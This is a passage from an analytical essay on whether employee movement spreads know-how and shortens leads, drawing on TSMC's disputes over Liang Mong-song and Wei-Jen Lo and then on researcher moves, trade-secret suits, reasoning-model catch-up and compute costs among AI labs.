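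*The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015), an article in the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth, is the most detailed account of what followed. It uses confidential court judgments but openly favours TSMC. When TSMC's head of research retired in 2006, the company split his job between two vice-presidents. Liang had apparently hoped for one of the posts, but they went to Wei-Jen Lo, a former Intel executive, and Jack Sun. Liang moved to a programme for improving older technologies and later testified that he had felt insulted. He left TSMC in early 2009.

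TSMC had tried to make leaving unattractive to Liang. Over 17 years it had paid him an average of more than NT$36 million (over US$1 million) a year. It held back half of his bonus shares, which he would lose if he worked for a competitor within two years. Franco and Filson describe engineers who accept low pay to learn, but Liang already had the know-how, so TSMC had to pay him to keep it from rivals.

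Six months after he resigned, Liang became a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which belongs to the Samsung group. He assured TSMC that he would not join Samsung, and TSMC paid him more than NT$100 million for the shares. He became chief technology officer of Samsung's logic chip division in July 2011, two months after the last payment and five months after his non-compete expired. Five former TSMC colleagues went to Samsung with him.

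In December 2014 Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometre FinFET chips. TSMC did not expect to produce its comparable 16-nanometre chips until the second half of 2015, which put Samsung at least six months ahead. TSMC's founder and chairman, Morris Chang, told investors that "we have fallen a little behind". Analysts expected TSMC to lose most of Apple's new orders, worth more than $1 billion.

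TSMC's evidence that Liang was responsible came from outside experts who examined four generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung had originally got its technology from IBM, and its 65-nanometre chips looked like IBM's. Its next three generations looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts found seven key areas of the process nearly identical. For example, Samsung's 28-nanometre transistors contained a diamond-shaped piece of silicon-germanium alloy, like TSMC's, while IBM's was U-shaped. The experts thought it could be hard to distinguish Samsung's FinFET chips from TSMC's by structure alone.

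This is striking evidence that the two rivals' technical approaches converged, but weaker evidence of how, because examining the chips under a microscope can't show how much Samsung copied from TSMC's chips and how much it learned from Liang and his colleagues. Samsung's engineers could have seen the diamond shape in TSMC's chips, just as TSMC's experts saw it in Samsung's. They would still have needed to work out how to make it at a good yield, and people with experience at TSMC would have helped most with that.

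ExtremeTech (2015) argued that Liang alone did not explain Samsung's rise, because advanced chip-making takes huge amounts of capital, hundreds of engineers and years of steady improvement. The dates partly support this view. Nearly three and a half years passed between Liang's formal arrival and mass production, even though Samsung already had factories and money. If he had been advising Samsung since 2009, as TSMC alleged, the gap was more than five years.

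Both explanations can be partly right. Samsung was already making advanced chips when Liang arrived, so it could use his know-how in ways a start-up could not have. He and his colleagues probably brought the date forward, perhaps by enough to account for a lead of only about six months. But Samsung might have caught up anyway, and part of its lead could have come from delays at TSMC. The lead didn't last. Herald Business' *Interview with Lin Hong-wen, adviser to Taiwan's Business Weekly* reports that by June 2026 TSMC's chairman was saying that competitors who hoped to catch up were dreaming. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Park (2026), in *Samsung foundry must spin off to succeed, former TSMC executive says*, also treats Samsung's foundry as not yet competitive.

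### A court order that came late

TSMC sued Liang in late 2011. It asked Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court to stop him from revealing its secrets, from telling Samsung about its research staff, and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The court granted the first two requests. It refused the third because his two-year non-compete had already run out, as the law firm TIPLO explains in *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

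On appeal, TSMC presented new evidence that Liang had been teaching ten experienced Samsung employees at a corporate university inside a Samsung factory complex. He had spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea to teach one three-hour course a week. In May 2014 the appeal judges barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015. According to TIPLO, no Taiwanese court had previously kept an executive from joining a competitor after a non-compete had expired. The reasoning resembles the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which a California court had rejected in 2002.

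The order probably had little effect on the lead. Chen reports that Liang was still at Samsung in January 2015, and by then the company was already producing the chips. When the Supreme Court ruled, the ban had only four months left.

The judgment also reveals less about the transfer of know-how than some headlines implied. Patterson (2015), in *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung*, wrote that Liang had leaked secrets including TSMC's 28-nanometre process. But all three of TSMC's requests concerned what Liang might do in future, and Samsung was not a defendant. TSMC's general counsel told Chen that the company had no plans to sue Samsung because doing so could have unintended consequences.

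### Liang at SMIC

Liang then moved to the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese foundry. Lien and Shen's *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* reported in October 2017 that he had recently started there and that people expected him to help SMIC begin producing FinFETs. By 2023 the company had made a 7-nanometre chip. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero* says Liang's reputation convinced some observers who had doubted that China could do this.

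Liang's reputation is poor evidence of what he contributed. SMIC had also obtained TSMC's know-how before he joined. More than ten years earlier, TSMC had taken SMIC's chips apart and found them nearly identical to its own, and it won a US lawsuit over patents and trade secrets. The advanced chip came about six years after Liang joined, again much longer than the few months an engineer may need to change jobs. His experience may well have sped up SMIC's progress, but SMIC also needed factories, equipment and many other engineers.

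Liang's moves to Samsung and SMIC give the precedent some support even after chip factories became expensive, because both companies hired him for his rare know-how. But both already operated foundries, so his moves helped existing companies compete with TSMC and did not create a new competitor.

### TSMC against Wei-Jen Lo

Taiwan now treats departures from TSMC as a matter of national security as well as of contract. In one recent case, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chip-making equipment, persuaded former colleagues to open confidential files for him to photograph. He wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines and win more of TSMC's business. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the last appeals of two of the former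 TSMC employees in July 2026. UDN's *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gives the two longest sentences as ten and six years.

The engineer had worked on yields at TSMC, yet he still wanted the files. His memory was evidently not enough, perhaps because TSMC's newest processes had advanced after he left. Some trade secrets are therefore written information that an honest employee would leave behind.

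Lo, who had won one of the two promotions in 2006, also became the subject of a dispute. He had run an Intel development factory in California before he joined TSMC in 2004, and at TSMC he helped bring the 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes into mass production. He retired in July 2025 and joined Intel that October. TSMC says that at his exit interview he talked about going to an academic institution and did not mention Intel (Thubron, *TSMC sues former VP for allegedly taking trade secrets to Intel*).

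In November 2025 TSMC sued a former executive who had left for Intel. It filed the case in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, relying on his employment contract, his non-compete agreement and Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act. TRT World's *TSMC sues former executive over Intel move, cites trade-secret risks* quotes the company's claim of a "high probability" that he would use its secrets or pass them to Intel. Prosecutors, who suspect him of breaking the National Security Act, opened a separate criminal investigation. Thubron's *Former TSMC exec who left for Intel has homes raided, devices seized* reports that they searched his homes, took computers and storage devices, and obtained a court's permission to seize his shares and property.

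Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that the company saw no merit in the allegations. In March 2026 the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reported that investigators had found many confidential files about processes still under development among the seized material, but it did not say that any of them had reached Intel (*與台積電結梁子還是來了 英特爾陳立武證實出席COMPUTEX發表演講*, 2026). *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July a government-backed research institute removed Lo from its website, where it had honoured him. Press reports up to early October 2026 mention neither a judgment in the civil case nor an indictment.

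It is too early to tell whether Lo's move will shorten TSMC's lead. Intel has the factories to use what he knows, so it could benefit more quickly than a newcomer. But any improvement at Intel will be hard to interpret because Lo, unlike Liang, was returning to a former employer. He had spent 18 years at Intel before he joined TSMC, and he may have learned much of what he knows about running a chip factory during that time.

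## Researcher movement and leads among AI labs

In January 2026, Luke Metz left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, and returned to OpenAI. Seven months later he joined Meta, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Many other researchers have moved in the past two years, so there is little doubt about the first step of the argument from Silicon Valley, that researchers move between competitors. It is much harder to find out what know-how they took with them, or whether their moves shortened any lab's lead.

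### Meta, Thinking Machines and Google DeepMind

In June 2025 Meta recruited heavily for its new superintelligence group. Its hires from OpenAI included Shengjia Zhao, who became the group's chief scientist a month later, and all three researchers in OpenAI's Zurich office. Meta was reportedly offering some people hundreds of millions of dollars and a few people billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Meta also hired founders of two young labs, Daniel Gross of Safe Superintelligence and Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines.

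On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that Metz, Barret Zoph and Sam Schoenholz were returning from Thinking Machines. Metz and Zoph had co-founded the start-up, and Schoenholz was on its founding team. Reports followed the next day that at least two more researchers were leaving.

Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion the previous July, but Kahn and Goldman think it could not match the cash that larger labs were paying and may have had trouble getting enough chips for its research. A former OpenAI researcher told them that money was the main reason for the departures. The researcher also suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising by hiring its best-known people. If so, the hiring made sense for OpenAI even if the recruits had learned nothing new while they were away.

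These moves ran in the opposite direction to those in Silicon Valley's chip industry, where inventors mostly left established companies for new ones. An established lab rehired people from its own spin-out, Thinking Machines, less than a year after the start-up launched. But Thinking Machines also recruited from other large labs, including Meta.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, lost several of its best-known people in mid-2026. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, left to run OpenAI's research on model architecture. Google had brought him back only in 2024, through a licensing deal that valued his start-up, Character.AI, at $2.5 billion. In the same week in June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, announced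 that he was going to Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

Jumper's case shows that a researcher's fame is a poor guide to how much know-how moves with him. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out that researchers outside DeepMind were already carrying the AlphaFold work forward. Anthropic gained an accomplished scientist, but his best-known achievement was no longer a secret. Shazeer may have taken more know-how with him, because he had helped run Google's current models and Google does not publish everything about how it trains them.

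Then in August Jeff Dean, who had been central to Google's AI strategy, left with at least three prominent colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reports that Google invested in the new company and agreed to supply it with cloud computing. Fairchild, by contrast, sued Rheem. Such an investment gives the parent a share of whatever its former employees achieve, so it can recover some of what it loses when they leave. Recovering that loss in advance through lower pay, as in Franco and Filson's model, would hardly work for people this expensive.

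Later that month Zoph left OpenAI again, this time for Google DeepMind, according to CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. He had previously spent six years at Google, so his return is as hard to interpret as Wei-Jen Lo's return to Intel.

### Why the counts disagree

No lab publishes a list of who joined and left, so counts of moves have to rely on the press or on public career profiles. The results vary even when the method hardly changes. Keenable, which makes a web-search tool, used it to produce two counts of direct moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. The tool took less than ten minutes for each. *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* (2026) found 48 moves, and *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) found 41.

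The counts differ partly because the lower one leaves out moves without a known month, moves to or from companies not classed as frontier labs, and people who left to found a company. It would therefore omit Dean and his colleagues, although the Silicon Valley precedent is mostly about spin-outs.

Both counts also depend on journalists, who write about famous researchers and large pay packages. An engineer who knows how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips can change jobs without press coverage. That engineer may have more knowledge useful to a rival than a famous scientist does, just as Fairchild's production staff knew things about yields that its researchers didn't. Nobody can turn 41 or 48 moves into a turnover rate to compare with the chip industry's without knowing how many researchers each lab employs.

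Investors publish retention rates, which also need careful interpretation. The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated the share of people hired over the previous two years who had stayed. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gives the firm's figures as 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

A fast-growing company will look better on this measure because its newest employees have had little time to leave. Suppose two companies each lose 20 percent of their staff a year. One has hired steadily over two years, while the other did all its hiring in the past six months. About 81 percent of the recent recruits will still be at the first company and about 95 percent at the second. Anthropic was growing fast, so this may explain some of its advantage.

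SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These ratios don't show how many people moved, since 11 moves against one and 110 against ten give the same ratio. They also need adjusting for the size of each lab. If DeepMind had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, three would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to DeepMind.

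Figures like these can be repeated as current after they are out of date. A year later, The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reported that engineers had been leaving DeepMind for Anthropic at "nearly 11 to 1", citing only "industry analyses". This looks like the 2025 figure, presented as if it described 2026.

### California's rule and the threat to leave

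OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where courts will not enforce non-competes. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was reinstated within days. Vanham and Gordon (2023) argue in *The OpenAI drama could only have happened in California* that the threat was credible only because nothing in the employees' contracts could stop them from moving. In China, by contrast, a non-compete can last two years, and they describe French law as not very different.

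So the freedom to leave can matter even when almost nobody goes. But Vanham and Gordon credited California's law only with helping the industry move fast and recover from setbacks, which is a narrower conclusion than the Silicon Valley precedent needs. They didn't mention Fairchild or claim that free movement shortens leads or makes companies' strategies alike. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and treats such movement as a reason leads in AI won't last.

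### xAI's lawsuits

A lab in California can still sue over trade secrets. On 28 August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking California's law on access to computer data, and fraud. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI alleges Li admitted in writing to taking secrets about Grok, the company's AI model.

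A federal court quickly issued a temporary order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its offer. The order worked much like a short non-compete, but the court based it on files Li had allegedly copied, not on what he remembered.

In September xAI sued OpenAI as well. It said eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and alleged that two of them, including Li, had copied source code or other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to refile. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI".

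xAI's amended complaint concentrated on Li. Its main argument, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, was that OpenAI had fallen behind in reinforcement learning and wanted what Li knew about it. Li had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, and xAI alleged that he discussed information connected with Grok 4, which it had released in July 2025. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said it never obtained any of xAI's secrets.

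Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that she considered questions about past projects routine in hiring. She wrote that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about previous work. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI took the case to a federal appeals court in July.

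The rulings concern what xAI could plausibly allege about OpenAI's own conduct. They did not decide whether Li took anything, and they don't rule out that other employees who moved brought know-how to OpenAI. They matter to the semiconductor precedent mainly because they show that a lab can hire several people from one competitor, ask them about their work and put them in similar jobs without committing misappropriation under California law, unless it also acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret.

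Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, compares the problem with a 2019 dispute between two makers of self-driving cars. An expert testified that the defendant could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. The court accepted this as evidence of copying. It also noted that the defendant had mounted its radar in the same unusual position on the roof as the plaintiff.

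Such clues are scarce in AI. Labs constantly release models with new abilities, so a sudden improvement proves little, and outsiders can't examine a model's training the way TSMC's experts examined Samsung's transistors. Even the developers have trouble tracing one ability to one piece of code. Beck Reed Riden also points out that suing early can weaken a company's later claims. By keeping Li out of OpenAI, xAI undermined its later argument that OpenAI had benefited from what he took.

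The result makes it hard for courts to stop know-how from moving and for anyone else to find out how much has moved. Lin ruled before hearing any testimony like that which Copple heard in the Motorola case, so the xAI case produced no comparable record.

### Paid to stay at home

DeepMind is based in London, where courts generally enforce reasonable non-competes. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of the lab's British staff had agreed not to join competitors for up to a year after leaving. Nolan puts the range at six to 12 months and says the researchers kept their normal salaries while they had no work to do.

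Paying employees while they are barred from joining a competitor makes the restriction easier to defend in court and easier for them to bear, though not necessarily welcome. In return for a year's salary, the lab delays a competitor's access to one person's know-how, which becomes more dated in the meantime. That could be worthwhile if the competitor needs that particular person, but much less so if it can learn the same thing from someone else or from a published paper.

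DeepMind also employs researchers in California, which allows a rare comparison of two legal systems within one company. If non-competes hold people back, its London staff should leave for rivals less often than similar staff in California, or take longer to start work at those rivals. SignalFire's 78 percent figure can't be used to test this because Nolan does not report it by location. Researchers in London also have fewer frontier labs nearby, which could keep them at DeepMind regardless of their contracts.

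### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. It found that the top place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. By comparison, British companies took about two years to match a new American semiconductor device.

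The British figure measures how long companies took to sell the same kind of device, while Epoch's is based on which model has the highest overall score. A model can lose first place to a competitor that used none of its techniques.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs each improve by one point a month and release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. Each new model then beats the competitor's latest by two points, so the lead changes hands every two months. Now suppose that one lab has a secret technique that adds one point to all its models, and the other lab never discovers it. The lead still changes hands every two months, because each new model from the lab without the technique still beats the competitor's latest by one point. The lead would stop changing hands only if the technique added more than two points.

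Rankings thus depend partly on release dates. The Straits Times reported in August 2026 that the flagship version of Google's latest Gemini model was months late. Public indexes leave out models that a lab has built but not released, whatever the lab has learned from them. Rankings can also overstate a lab's lead in know-how, since a lab might stay on top for a year because it spent more on training, without knowing anything its competitors did not.

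Epoch's other estimate is closer to a measure of a lead. Epoch estimated that in 2026 the best open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models of any kind. That gap is how much longer open models took to reach a given level of performance, but it doesn't show whether they reached it in the same way.

Hiring is unlikely to explain most of that short delay. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and Kahn and Goldman note that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built competitive models without recruiting from the same pool of talent as the American labs. If companies that hire few people from the leaders are only four months behind, know-how must also be spreading quickly by other routes. Irwin and Klenow's finding that memory-chip makers learned as much from foreign producers as from domestic ones also suggests that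 know-how can spread without hiring.

The real gap may be longer than the estimated four months. Developers can choose training data that resembles the benchmarks, or train their models on answers from a leading model. Either could raise an open model's score more than its usefulness for ordinary work.

### How OpenAI's reasoning models worked

Reasoning models allow a closer test, because the first one and several of its rivals have known release dates. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The company reported that o1's results kept improving when it spent more computing power on this training and when it gave the model longer to think about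 each question.

OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anyone who wanted to match o1 knew roughly what OpenAI had done and that it had worked, but had to work out the details themselves.

DeepSeek published one such recipe in January 2025 with its model R1. It used a method called group relative policy optimisation, which it had already described in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets a score A that compares it with the rest of the group:

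A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. Because each attempt is compared with the rest of the group, this method also doesn't need the second model that older methods used to estimate how good each attempt was.

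DeepSeek tested the method on an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first giving it human-written examples of reasoning. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent, slightly above the 79.2 percent DeepSeek reported for the full version of o1.

### How rivals caught up

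| Company | First widely available reasoning model | Months after the o1 preview | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite preview, 20 November 2024 (R1: 20 January 2025) | 2.3 (4.3) | Its own work on published methods, after o1 showed that the approach could succeed |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 3.2 | Its own research, with some help from an experienced hire |
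| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Its own work, but with little evidence about how it began |
| xAI | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 5.2 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | Its own research, possibly with know-how from former OpenAI staff |

DeepSeek is the hardest case to explain by hiring, for the reason Kahn and Goldman give. The main alternative explanation is that it trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained some text from OpenAI's models.

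Distillation may have improved the underlying model, but it is a weaker explanation for its reasoning ability. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so competitors had only summaries and final answers to copy. R1-Zero also improved through rewards for its own attempts. Other researchers could partly check this part of DeepSeek's account because the company published its method and the weights of both models, but they could not check everything about the data it had used earlier.

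Google had relevant knowledge of its own. In 2022 its researchers published an influential paper showing that language models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*, Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 specifically to improve its reasoning models. He probably helped, but he returned from Character.AI shortly before o1 came out, so he can't have brought inside knowledge of OpenAI's method.

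The case that hiring spread knowledge of reasoning models is strongest at Anthropic. Jan Leike moved there from OpenAI in May 2024, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. Both had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper in which OpenAI trained models to judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They understood this line of research well and may have known about OpenAI's o1 model before the public did. But there is no evidence that they used confidential information from OpenAI, and Anthropic released its reasoning model later than Google and DeepSeek, neither of which had such obvious help from former OpenAI researchers.

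The evidence is too thin to tell whether xAI got its techniques from its founders, who came from several leading labs, or from DeepSeek's published method. Grok 3 appeared four weeks after DeepSeek published, which is a short time to train and test a large model from scratch, so xAI had probably started earlier. xAI later said in its own lawsuit that by the summer of 2025 it believed it was ahead of OpenAI in the same techniques. The claim served xAI's case, but it suggests that little remained of OpenAI's original advantage.

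In June 2025, Meta hired people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Trapit Bansal and Hongyu Ren. This was nine months after the o1 preview and at least three months after the five companies in the table had released reasoning models of their own, so the recruits did not bring Meta a technique that only OpenAI had. Even so, hiring may well have been Meta's best way to catch up, much as it was for Samsung when it recruited Liang Mong-song.

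### When did the lead begin?

The table starts from the day OpenAI released its o1 preview, but its lead may have begun earlier. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers were excited about a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. If Q* was an early stage of the work behind o1, OpenAI may have been ahead for well over a year by the time R1 came out.

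The report also gave competitors ten months' warning of what OpenAI was working on. News of the project seems to have leaked during development, as Mansfield found in other industries. A lab with strong researchers could start a similar project based on a rumour, and o1 later showed that it was worth continuing.

Labs that matched the technique did not all reach the same level. The Decoder wrote in June 2026 that Google's reasoning models still had not caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Google had introduced its first only three months after o1. British chip companies had also matched new devices and still fallen behind. OpenAI was the only lab with the general method for a short time, but an advantage in practical skill at using it may have lasted longer and is harder to date.

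The labs' technical approaches clearly converged, since five competitors adopted the same general method within six months. They seem to have adopted it mainly because they could see that it worked, which is also why Motorola and Sprague switched to the monolithic circuit. Reasoning models are an unusually visible example, because OpenAI announced the approach and DeepSeek published a way to reproduce it. Techniques that no lab has announced could stay exclusive for much longer, and hiring might be a rival's only way to learn of them.

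## Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Even if hiring is the only way to learn an unannounced technique, the recruit still needs somewhere to use it. The engineers who left Shockley and Fairchild could start their own companies with money from a camera maker or a few private investors. An AI lab costs far more, a handful of companies own most of the equipment, and the know-how takes a different form.

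### The cost of starting

Fairchild's founders began with a loan of $1.38 million. More than 30 companies turned down Arthur Rock, who was helping them look for a backer, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). Intel began with $3 million in 1968. Noyce and Moore put in $245,000 each, and Rock added $10,000 and raised $2.5 million by selling debentures that investors could convert into shares, according to Intel's 35th-anniversary history. Adjusted for US consumer prices, these sums are about $16 million for Fairchild and about $28 million for Intel in today's money.

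The most expensive AI training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 run in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*).

A new lab can rent computing power instead of building a data centre, but renting is expensive too. Epoch AI modelled a generic one-gigawatt site and estimated its yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, including the cost of equipment spread over its life. That is about $23 million a day for the whole site. Intel's starting capital would have paid for a little over a day, and the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised would last about 12 weeks. A start-up doesn't need a gigawatt on its first day, but its established competitors spend on this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion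 on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

The best reply is that matching an existing model takes much less computation than making it first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates in a footnote that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a tenth of a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a leading model's performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

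Followers can save money because most of a lab's research spending goes on finding out what works. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, researchers run experiments, generate data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went on final runs. If a recruit's knowledge let a rival skip 80 percent of the exploration, repeating that work would cost the rival about $1.4 billion instead of $5 billion.

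If followers save this much, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu checked this with figures that two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax, as expected, but only 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if one family of video models is excluded, although Denain and Wu consider that adjustment too severe. They call the evidence inconclusive. Both companies used most of their research compute for work other than final runs, so they still needed experiments of their own, whatever they had learned from the leaders.

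Matching last year's model also doesn't end a lead if the leader has moved on. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Know-how can close a gap like that only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one. Epoch AI doubts that it does, since large labs can also copy small ones and hire their researchers. Even a lab that understood a new model completely on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference, but doesn't rule it out.

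None of this stops a rich company from using what a recruit knows. Meta and Google already have the chips, so they count as quick builders in the earlier lead-time calculation. High costs reduce the number of companies that can benefit from hiring, but they do little to protect a leader from the few that still can.

### Who owns the chips

A new AI lab may have to get its money or computing power from a competitor, whereas Fairchild's lender made aerial cameras and had no chip business to protect. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, own more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and that Google controls the most.

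Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before its planned share listing, shows how close these ties can be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. All three also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, which brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. They build or sell competing models too, and Anthropic warned investors that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own products.

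Fairchild could sue its spin-outs, but it did not own the furnaces they needed. If a few companies control the equipment, a researcher with a good idea has more reason to join one of them than to compete with it. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records and found a pattern of this kind. Moves from universities to industry increased, mainly because young researchers were joining companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees.

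That result is only indirect evidence about frontier labs. The earnings and employment figures end around 2021, and the study follows people leaving universities rather than moving between labs. Its definition of an established company is also strict. Facebook, now Meta, was only 17 years old in 2021, so it would probably not have counted.

New labs can raise money easily, at least if their founders are famous, but by January 2026 they had released little. Thinking Machines, then valued at about $12 billion, had released some research and one product, a tool called Tinker for adapting open models to particular tasks. Safe Superintelligence had raised $1 billion in late 2024 and had yet to release a model. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, had said it might wait for a fundamental breakthrough first, so the lack of a product doesn't prove failure. Kahn and Goldman point out that young labs have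 no customers to serve and can use most of their compute for research. But they buy fewer chips than the established labs, which are priority customers for Nvidia, the main supplier.

Anthropic is the strongest counterexample. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and in the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion. Like Intel, it is a spin-out that started while entry was still fairly cheap and became a leader. A lab that starts now has to match a company that spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months.

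An AI lab also has to order computing capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could go bankrupt if its growth turned out to be five times a year instead of ten. Outside lenders can take on some of this risk. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing most of the debt. Lenders would probably not offer a new lab anything similar.

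There may be more computing power to compete for than these figures suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that most of the world's AI compute probably wasn't going to frontier AI. The owners of that compute could rent some of it to newcomers, but the newcomers would be bidding against everyone who wants to run existing models. Epoch found in the same month that this demand was growing much faster than supply.

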